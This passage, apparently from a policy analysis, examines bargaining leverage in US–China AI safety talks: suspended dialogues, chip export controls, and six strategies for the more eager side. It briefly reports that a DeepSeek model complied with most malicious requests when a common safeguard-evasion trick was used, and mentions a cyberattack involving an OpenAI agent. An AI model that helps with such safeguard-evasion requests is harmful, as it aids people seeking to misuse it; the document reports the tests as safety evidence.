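Washington made no concession. It approved nearly $2 billion of further arms sales to Taiwan in October 2024, including an advanced air defence system, and the Trump administration approved a package worth more than $11 billion in December 2025. US law makes it policy to provide Taiwan with defensive weapons, and stopping would have alarmed American allies in the region. Beijing was demanding far too much in exchange for another meeting.

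The threat may still have made sense for Beijing. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States and is building more, so it had little desire to discuss limits or reveal its plans. If another round of talks was worth 0.5 to Beijing and an end to the arms sales was worth 20, then by the break-even rule described earlier, a threat would be worthwhile even with a one-in-forty chance of working.

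Beijing continued some cooperation on nuclear weapons. In September 2024, it notified Washington before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and two months later Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement. It had given up a forum where the Americans could press it about its arsenal, but it still took steps that suited it. A selective suspension like this is easy to maintain because the government gives up only the cooperation it values least.

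The consultations did not resume while Biden was president. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin called for fewer nuclear weapons at the end of a summit, according to The Straits Times. They did so after further American arms sales, so Beijing was evidently willing to discuss nuclear weapons without getting what it had asked for in 2024.

### Raising export controls without walking out

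Beijing has complained about export controls in the AI talks since Geneva, when Washington was more eager for talks, but it has not publicly refused to attend over the controls. Washington responded by continuing to tighten them. In December 2024, the Commerce Department added restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips.

The two governments said in August 2024 that they would hold a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time, but they never held one under Biden. The long gap that followed is poor evidence that Beijing was withholding talks as a tactic. The American election was less than three months away, and neither government had much reason to start something the next president might drop. Trump's team then showed little interest.

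When the leaders revived the dialogue in May 2026, ch

ips were not part of the public bargain, and MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that discussion of the controls was conspicuously absent from the summit. Four months later, Bessent proposed the incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the controls stayed out of those talks too, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Beijing agreed to the proposal within the week.

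Like the Lima statement, this is evidence that Beijing does not always demand concessions in exchange for AI talks. Xi was about to arrive for a state visit and Trump wanted results, so it was a good moment to ask for a chip concession. If Beijing asked for one privately, it still agreed to the channel without any visible reward.

Chinese state media still connect the two issues. On 12 November, a China Daily editorial called it contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China. But the newspaper supported the dialogue and called on both countries to put cooperation first and manage their differences. This argument makes American policy look hypocritical and may help Beijing ask for relief from the restrictions later, but it does not make relief a condition for talking.

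### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department gave Beijing an obvious reason to walk out by issuing a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

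The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk that buyers would divert them to China. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. It also repealed a Biden-era global licensing rule, but this conceded little to Beijing because the department had already said in 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

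The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, gave a domestic reason for the timing. Journalists had reported that the Commerce Department ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and Lutnick was under pressure to look tougher. Reuters added that Trump often takes or threatens punitive action on technology before meetings with Beijing. He may therefore have wanted something to bargain with in Shenzhen, though no public account of the meeting mentions an offer to soften the rule.

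The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Six days earlier, Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the AI dialogue. The Commerce Department may have wanted to shift blame for the awkward timing. But if its account is right, Bessent, the main American supporter of the talks, either expected them to survive the rule or was willing to risk losing them.

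American officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries. The commerce ministry expressed firm opposition and warned of countermeasures, but urged Washington to settle differences through consultation. Neither ministry's reported comments mentioned the AI dialogue.

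Xi went ahead with the summit and met Trump at the airport, which Ng reported he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. On the day they met, China's commerce ministry said a new working group on agricultural trade would soon hold its first meeting. Earlier in the month, Beijing had also complained without breaking off talks. Xinhua reported that He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about recent American trade restrictions in a video call on 6 November, and that both governments agreed to keep using their trade consultations.

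In a Cold War parallel, Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports in May 1972, two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit. Soviet leaders had long wanted the summit, and they received him anyway. A host can have enough at stake in a visit to tolerate a provocation just before it.

Xi was hosting the APEC summit and still had tariff cuts to secure, so his restraint may have had little to do with AI. It is unclear whether the separate AI round due in November took place. If it did not, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Beijing quietly postponed it because of the chip rule or the two governments failed to agree on a date. The public record shows only that Beijing did not openly suspend the AI dialogue to punish Washington.

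### Concessions made in advance

Looking only at suspended talks underestimates how well threats work. A government that fears a walkout may give in before one happens, or even hold back a sanction before the other side makes any threat. The only evidence of the most successful pressure may therefore be a measure that officials prepared but never issued.

Reuters reported one such case in May 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese spy balloon that February, the State Department held back several planned measures against China, including export rules affecting Huawei, the telecommunications company, and sanctions over the treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Rick Waters, who led the department's China policy, passed on guidance from Secretary of State Antony Blinken in an internal email to postpone actions unrelated to the balloon. Waters wrote that they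 could revisit those actions in a few weeks. Reuters' sources said many of the measures had still not gone ahead three months later.

Waters' email said the delay would let the department focus on a measured response to the balloon. People familiar with the decision told Reuters that officials also wanted to limit the damage to relations, and Blinken was hoping to reschedule a trip to Beijing he had postponed. Biden and Xi did not agree to AI talks until that November, so those talks were not the motive. The Commerce Department still blacklisted a number of Chinese companies during the same months, so Washington did not stop all pressure on China.

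The delay produced little visible benefit. When Blinken visited Beijing in June 2023, he asked China to restore communication between the two militaries, but China refused. Beijing may not have known which measures he had held back, in which case it could hardly have felt obliged to reciprocate.

The Financial Times reported a broader freeze in July 2025. Citing current and former officials, it said the administration had told the Commerce Department's export control office to avoid tough moves against China, in order to protect trade negotiations and help Trump get a meeting with Xi. In December, the newspaper reported that Washington had also dropped plans to sanction China's main civilian spy agency over a large hacking campaign, to avoid upsetting the trade truce.

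These reports rely largely on anonymous officials, some of whom disagreed with the policy, but public events were consistent with them. In April 2025, Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed course in July, and Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal on magnets made from rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates.

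Later that year, Washington extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths. In the truce that followed, both governments suspended those measures for a year.

Beijing won these concessions by restricting materials that American factories needed and could not quickly buy elsewhere. It had no official AI dialogue to withhold in 2025. The hawks are right that Washington has traded away export controls and delayed measures to protect diplomacy, but in the known cases it did so in return for minerals, trade terms and summits.

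None of these reports describes a measure that officials held back to protect AI talks, and the November chip rule points the other way.

### Does Beijing still want chip relief?

MLex attributed the absence of export controls from the May summit partly to Beijing being less eager for relief as China pushes to make its own technology. China has sometimes even discouraged purchases of American chips. In September 2025, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Beijing may not want large imports of American chips while it is trying to build up its own chipmakers.

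This weakens the incentive to withhold AI talks to get chips. In the earlier example, B valued the talks at 2 and the concession at 5, so it needed a 29% chance of success to justify a threat. If the concession is worth only 1, the threat has to work at least 67% of the time. Beijing would also find it awkward to demand chips after telling its companies that they could do without them.

However, the value of chip relief depends on which chips it covers. Few Chinese companies have ordered the H200, but many still want access to the best American hardware, including by renting it abroad. Beijing's angry response to the November rule suggests it cares about that access. Beijing could also have been defending a principle, since Guo objected to Washington regulating business between other countries, or protesting mainly for appearances.

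If chips matter less to Beijing, it could find lower tariffs or a change in American policy on Taiwan relatively more attractive to ask for. The 2024 suspension shows that too large a demand can fail, but tariff concessions are easier to trade in small amounts, and the officials who handle tariffs also handle the AI dialogue.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Who wanted the talks more? | What was the demand? | What was the concession? | How and when did talks resume? |
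|---|---|---|---|---|
| US delay of arms talks, 1969 | Moscow, in Nixon's view; he probably overestimated it | Soviet help on Vietnam | None visible | Washington dropped the delay in June; talks opened in November |
| China's suspension after Pelosi's visit, 2022 | Washington, at least on military talks | None stated at first; later an end to sanctions on Li and to the listing of a police institute | The institute's removal from the Entity List | Climate talks after about three months; military talks in stages from late 2023 to September 2024 |
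| China's suspension of arms control consultations, 2024 | Washington | An end to arms sales to Taiwan | None | Not under Biden; the leaders discussed nuclear weapons in November 2026 |
| Complaints about export controls in AI talks, from 2024 | Washington in 2024; unclear in 2026 | Relief from controls, but not as a public condition for attending | None clearly linked to the talks | No declared suspension; next official AI discussion in September 2026 |
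| US chip rule before Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear | China objected to the rule but set no condition for AI talks | None known | No declared suspension; unclear whether the November round took place |

In all three suspensions, the government that withheld talks eventually returned to some form of discussion without getting its main demand. This suggests that the other side can often wait out a suspension, especially when the demand concerns a war or Taiwan. The suspensions are weaker evidence about small demands, such as the one concerning the police institute, which succeeded.

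Five cases are far too few to estimate how often threats succeed, and only three of them were suspensions. Even if each suspension had a 30% chance of winning its main demand, all three would fail about a third of the time. The true success rate could therefore still be high enough to make threats worthwhile for a government that values the talks very little.

Historians also have less evidence of Beijing's motives than of Nixon's. They can read Nixon's letters and Kissinger's notes of his conversations, but Beijing has not opened its files on the 2022 or 2024 suspensions. Chinese officials may have considered those suspensions successful if they mainly wanted to punish Washington or satisfy an audience at home.

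No government has openly suspended the AI talks, so the closest precedents concern dialogues that Beijing valued for different reasons. In the police institute case, American officials could grant China's demand with an administrative decision, gave up little by doing so, and urgently wanted what China offered in return. The case suggests that if Beijing did withhold AI talks, a similar kind of demand would be most likely to succeed. A licence for a limited number of chips might meet these conditions after a serious AI accident, if Washington badly needed information that only Beijing had.

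## What can the more eager side do about it?

A government that expects its rival to demand a concession can prepare. In the bargaining example, A concedes 4 to B because A values the talks at 10, B values them at only 2, neither gets anything without them, and A has something to concede. A can try to change any of these facts. Analysts, most of them American and advising Washington, have proposed six ways to do this.

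### Keeping chips off the agenda

The bargaining case for compartmentalization is that B attends for its own sake, without a side payment, when A has no concession to offer.

Writing for Brookings in July 2026, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed leaving export controls, policy on open-source models and Chinese access to American models out of the AI talks. Each government would explain which risks it had found and how it was dealing with them, but they would not negotiate, and neither would make its safety measures depend on the other's. Their example is Lima, where, in their view, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of their statement on nuclear weapons, because each already wanted humans to stay in control. Thorbecke also wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest, with no trading of tariff truces or chip access for safety promises.

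If the more eager side tests its models for its own reasons, it will keep testing them even if the other side walks out of the talks, so threatening to leave gives the other side less leverage. But this approach works poorly for measures that would slow a country's companies down, because each government has a reason to wait for the other to act first. MacCarthy and Schonander accept this limit and would postpone restrictions on releasing models until the two governments trust each other more.

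Both governments must agree to keep issues separate, since either one can link them. Washington can refuse to discuss chips in an AI meeting, but it can't stop Beijing from staying away until a chip rule changes. If the talks alone would leave Beijing even slightly worse off, it has no reason to come.

Washington can still, by itself, send negotiators with no authority over chips and make export decisions on a timetable separate from the talks. It also has to keep attending the AI talks during disputes over other issues, which means giving up some threats. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use the talks to press China to restrict open-source models, since Beijing would see this as a backdoor attempt to hold China back.

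The September 2026 talks are encouraging because the negotiators left out chip controls and Beijing still agreed to the incident channel. The weak point is that Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations, also has a large role in the AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains that this is partly because the AI dialogue grew out of those negotiations. Washington could give the AI talks to a separate team without asking Beijing, but that team would probably have less influence with Trump.

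### Paying with chips

Shortly before the May summit, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the online magazine The Wire China that Washington might offer to loosen or remove its chip controls as a "sweetener" for an agreement to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. Under the agreement, both governments would review models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and companies would stop publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Mallaby would not give up the controls without getting something in return, and he thought talks could start while they were still in place.

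Openly offering a concession doesn't improve the more eager side's bargaining position, but it can get the other side to accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. Suppose Mallaby's agreement is worth 30 to Washington and leaves Beijing worse off by 5, because Chinese companies would lose customers for their open models. If looser chip controls are worth 12 to Beijing, the whole package leaves it better off by 7. The package leaves Washington better off by 25 if its loss from loosening the controls is 5, but worse off by 5 if that loss is 35.

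The main dispute is therefore about how much the controls are worth. Mallaby supported them in January 2023 because he thought they could keep China from building the most advanced AI. By 2026 he thought China was only six months behind and doubted the controls achieved much. McGuire, his colleague at the Council, told him the shortage of chips would hurt China more as models needed more computing power. Today's gap can't settle the dispute, because McGuire's claim is about the future.

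Mallaby's hopes for a deal come partly from an eight-day book tour of four Chinese cities, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and was surprised that people raised safety without being asked. But his translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby also mentions an objection from Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School that an AI treaty would be harder to write than a nuclear weapons treaty, because dangerous and ordinary uses of AI are difficult to tell apart.

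Singer says Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety in 2026, just as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. If he is right that both countries now take extreme risks seriously, trading chips for safety would mean making a concession to get talks that Beijing has its own reasons to hold.

Mallaby and Singer want partly different things. Mallaby would make concessions to get a demanding agreement, while Singer wants a narrow discussion of how to test models. The present dialogue is much closer to what Singer wants. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, without a commitment to slow AI development. It would be hard to justify trading advanced chips for that.

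Letting Chinese companies rent computing power instead of buying chips might reduce the risk that China would keep the chips and drop its promises. Washington could license the companies to use chips in data centres outside China for a year at a time, and let the licences expire if Beijing broke the agreement. Some risk would remain, because the companies could still train powerful models during that year.

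### Maximum pressure with narrow talks

McGuire sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate seriously. Washington could loosen export controls and hope for good faith, wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or apply "maximum pressure" by tightening the controls to widen its lead. He prefers pressure, combined with talks limited to safety. He would stop Chinese companies from buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud or making their own with American technology.

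McGuire would keep the controls whether or not the talks succeed, so they would lower the value of a deal to Beijing as much as they lower its walk-away value. This would not help Washington in the bargaining. In the example, B would still gain only 2 from the talks, and A would still give up 4.

Pressure can reduce the concessions Beijing gets for joining talks only if it makes the talks themselves more valuable to Beijing. McGuire expects it to do so, because Chinese leaders who saw a wide and growing American lead and feared what American models could do to them would want a deal that limited those models even slightly. McGuire also thinks Beijing would be more likely to keep such a deal, because it would expect Washington to use its better models to detect and punish cheating.

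Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo published during the May summit, makes a similar case. It calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, which together might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that their prospects are best when the United States has a large advantage. It also expects a close race to make companies rush releases and governments hesitate to regulate.

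The memo cites American government tests of a DeepSeek model as evidence that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The tests are strong evidence that the model's safeguards were weak, but they don't show that falling further behind would make DeepSeek more careful. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict.

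Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that the memo doesn't explain how deeper safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". The news site Domino Theory quotes his warning that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and illicit copying would make technical talks "harder, not easier". If pressure convinced Beijing that the talks were a form of containment, Washington would have to make larger concessions to get them.

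The Chinese reaction gives Triolo some support. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the memo "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised tougher measures instead of cooperation. McGuire has also told Politico that a lead would let Washington write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, which is almost exactly what Chinese analysts fear.

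In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate on verifying an AI agreement. Governments might one day check compliance through features built into the chips. Ding also doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, but accepts that the controls might be worth the damage to cooperation.

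Events since May do not settle the argument. Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September, and Xi met Trump days after the November chip rule, so pressure has not ended the talks. But Triolo worried about how useful the talks would be, and outsiders can't yet judge that. Chinese interest grew after Mythos appeared, as McGuire's theory would predict, but Mythos came from American progress, not from tighter controls on China.

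Pressure could also make Beijing want a deal that Washington no longer wants. Bessent told CNBC in May that the two governments would not be having the same discussions if China held the lead that the United States did. By the same logic, Americans with a two-year lead might see little reason to limit their own models, even modestly.

### Giving Beijing its own reasons to talk

A can also try to make B value the talks more. A danger that alarms both governments equally doesn't change the concession A has to make, so Washington would gain most from evidence that is new to Beijing or concerns a danger China is more exposed to.

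Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy under Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the idea of discussing AI safety "the cold shoulder" but gradually realised that there was no major downside. This suggests that American persuasion made China less opposed to talks but not eager for them.

Mythos had a bigger effect, including in Washington. According to Gewirtz, senior Trump officials had openly mocked AI safety. Anthropic announced the model's abilities on 7 April, and by 6 May the *Wall Street Journal* was reporting that the two governments were considering talks. A model that can break into computer systems seems to persuade officials faster than a theoretical argument.

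Washington could privately tell Beijing what it learns from testing Chinese models. If American testers found that a Chinese open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to listen. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main centre for testing AI models, would be an awkward diplomatic partner because it also publishes assessments of Chinese companies' models, some of which the Asia Society considers politicised.

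Either country can publish details of accidents without waiting for the other. Thorbecke mentions that Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, has wondered what would have happened if it had not disclosed a cyberattack involving an OpenAI agent. He wants "100x more transparency". But a public report can also teach attackers, and a government that hears only about American accidents may conclude that such accidents are an American problem.

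MacCarthy, in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, points out that Washington and Moscow, though rivals, worked together on ways to verify arms control agreements, including satellite monitoring and inspection techniques. He thinks American and Chinese experts could similarly compare ways of testing whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons.

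Cyberattacks are a harder topic than threats from terrorists because, although both countries are exposed to cyberattacks, each government sees the other as a likely culprit. After the May summit, Trump said that when he raised cybersecurity with Xi, Xi talked about American attacks, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

### Kimmel's survey of possible topics

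Kimmel's survey of seven former American officials and six AI safety or Track 2 participants can help identify topics that would give both governments a reason to talk. The respondents scored twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress, given how often US–China dialogues fail. Value was the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

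Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on these topics would be valuable, though the Track 2 group considered the topics more urgent. They disagreed more about feasibility, which the former officials put above 50% only for nuclear risk and fixing open-source software.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that present or near-future models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
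- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors, such as terrorists
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Nuclear risk is the only one of the four leading topics that the former officials gave a better than even chance. The other three rank high because of their perceived value, the Track 2 group's optimism, or both. The former officials also thought fixing open-source software was feasible, but it is not among the leading topics.

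Kimmel favours the first three because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. Kimmel suggests a working group on one or two topics that would begin by sharing information neither government would lose much by revealing. The Asia Society also considers weapons risks a promising place to start. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they could help spread nuclear weapons, so Washington has relevant expertise. China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as risks.

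The sample is too small to support a precise ranking. If one former official had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the former officials' average would have risen by nearly 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Because Kimmel found the respondents through contacts and referrals, their backgrounds may also explain much of the gap between the two groups. People who take part in Track 2 talks presumably believe that talking works, while people who sat through failed official meetings have reason to doubt it.

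The survey also provides little evidence about leverage. Kimmel did not ask what either government would give up for progress on a topic, and the former officials could only estimate what Beijing would accept. The survey is more useful as a shortlist of topics that might interest both governments than as a forecast.

### Needing the talks less

A can also reduce what it would lose without the talks, which means it has to concede less and is harder to threaten. In the earlier hostage example, A should have conceded 6 if it thought B was more than 60% likely to leave. If A's own precautions already give it 3 of the 10 it wants from the dialogue, it should concede 6 only if it thinks B is more than 86% likely to leave.

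Domestic safety rules are the most direct option. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it better at home without stifling competition. In June 2026, the US government issued an executive order asking developers to give it up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release. The Asia Society notes that taking part is voluntary and that the tests focus mainly on cyberattacks.

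American policy has also been erratic, which makes testing a poor substitute for talks. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises this volatility for undercutting safety. In April, the White House had also pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic.

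Even a stable system would mostly cover American models. It might have prevented the OpenAI accident in Australia, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

Work with other countries can fill part of this gap. In November 2024, the United States and its partners launched a network of government AI safety institutes to share research and testing methods. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Washington convened the launch meeting in San Francisco without inviting China, a few months after the disappointing talks in Geneva. Such a network gives Washington partners that Beijing can't take away, but leaving China out may strengthen Beijing's belief that Americans use safety to write rules without China.

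Track 2 talks are a substitute that includes China. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former official who has taken part in the talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". Officials rarely have time to discuss one problem for 100 hours. Ryan Hass, who also takes part, says some meetings seem to achieve nothing, but there are occasional sudden advances. Such meetings would help Washington understand Chinese thinking, but they can't replace an official incident channel.

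Better domestic protection is probably the safest of the six strategies, because Beijing can't veto it and it helps even if the talks go well. The main obstacle is American politics. Many policymakers fear that regulation would help China win the AI race, and some companies already see the voluntary tests as the beginning of a licensing system.

### Making a suspension unrewarding

Suspending talks has rarely won the suspending side its main demand, and A can make it even less attractive to B by never granting concessions in advance. Suppose A agrees to a concession worth 5 to B. If A grants it all on the first day, then halfway through the dialogue B would lose only 1 by leaving, which is the remaining half of the talks' value. If A spreads the concession evenly over the dialogue, B would also lose the half it has not yet received, for a total loss of 3.5. Tariff cuts are easier to spread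 out this way than a shipment of chips.

Paying in instalments has a drawback for Beijing, because Washington could also threaten to stop the payments. The two governments might therefore need to agree in advance what each instalment is for, such as a completed exercise or an agreed definition of an incident.

Quiet technical channels could also help. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet often, as regulators in some other fields do. A government that wants to show its public it is angry gains little by cancelling a meeting few people know about. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing could use its cancellation of military talks as a public punishment. Postponing a session on testing models for chemical weapons risks would attract much less attention.

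Diplomats can also agree on the purpose of the next meeting before it starts, as Hass wants. That would leave less room for surprise demands. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

But a channel can be too quiet. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where people who know how to test models often can't make decisions and decision-makers often lack the expertise. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president. Kimmel argues that public support from leaders gives officials cover to do practical work. A working group could probably meet quietly if both presidents had clearly authorised it, but their support would also make it more noticeable when one of them withdrew.

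### Which strategies work together?

| Strategy | What it changes | Can A do it alone? | How soon could it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips off the agenda | Removes one way for A to pay | Partly; B can still stay away | At once |
| Pay with chips | Raises what B gets from a deal | No; B must accept and keep its promises | Fairly soon |
| Maximum pressure | Raises or lowers the value of talks to B | Largely, though allies' help matters | Probably years |
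| Share evidence of danger | Raises the value of talks to B | Partly; B must believe it | Months, or weeks after a shock |
| Need the talks less | Raises A's walk-away value | Largely | Months to years |
| Make suspension unrewarding | Raises what B loses by leaving | Mostly | From the first threat |

Some of these strategies undermine each other. Once Washington has traded chips for safety concessions, it will struggle to convince Beijing that chips are off the agenda. McGuire wants both pressure and compartmentalization, which are easier to combine. But pressure may spoil attempts to share evidence, because Chinese officials who already suspect containment could see an American warning about a Chinese model as an excuse for new restrictions. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong describes a related paradox in which both countries may become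 less secure as each tries harder to gain security through a technological lead.

Tighter controls might also take until 2028 to produce the lead that Anthropic wants, but they can cause suspicion the next day. Even if pressure works as McGuire hopes, Washington could have years of poor talks before it gets better ones.

A might also pretend to care less about the talks. If B believed that A valued them at 4, B would expect a payment of 1 instead of 4, saving A 3. But acting uninterested probably means letting some meetings lapse. If each six months without talks exposes A to harm worth 2, the pretence is worthwhile only if it works within about nine months. If the harm doubles to 4, it must work within about four and a half months.

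Pretending not to care also makes it nearly impossible to persuade the other government that the danger is urgent. If Bessent warned Beijing about models that threaten every bank in China and then said he was too busy for the next meeting, Beijing would probably doubt the warning.

For Washington, the combination with the fewest conflicts is probably domestic testing, Track 2 talks, a quiet working group on weapons risks, and no chip concessions in exchange for Beijing's attendance. This would not win major limits on Chinese AI. To get those, Washington will probably have to offer something large in return, such as the chips Mallaby has in mind or limits on American models.

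### If Beijing is the more eager side

Beijing could use the same strategies. In September, Xiao called sustained dialogue a strategic necessity, and an American negotiator might quote that phrase when asking China to buy more American crops.

- *Keep other issues out.* Beijing could stop raising chips and refuse to discuss farm purchases or Taiwan in the AI talks. Its commerce ministry would find this difficult while it handles AI and trade together.
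- *Pay openly.* It could restrict the release of its most dangerous open-weight models, which Washington wants. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open. If Beijing planned such restrictions anyway, it would give up little by offering them.
- *Apply pressure.* It could limit rare earth exports, as it did in 2025. This has worked in trade disputes, but it would help American hawks argue that China can't be a partner in safety.
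- *Raise American interest.* It could share test results on dangerous uses of Chinese models. Americans may see a warning that terrorists could misuse a Chinese model as a threat unless Beijing also offers to help prevent it.
- *Need the talks less.* It could improve its cyber defences and domestic rules, and work through the United Nations or the World AI Cooperation Organization it has proposed. Neither body could tell it quickly what had gone wrong inside an American laboratory.
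- *Make an American exit unrewarding.* It could spread any purchases over several years and build ties with American technical agencies that might outlast a president. CAISI's problems in 2026 suggest that even those ties could be fragile.
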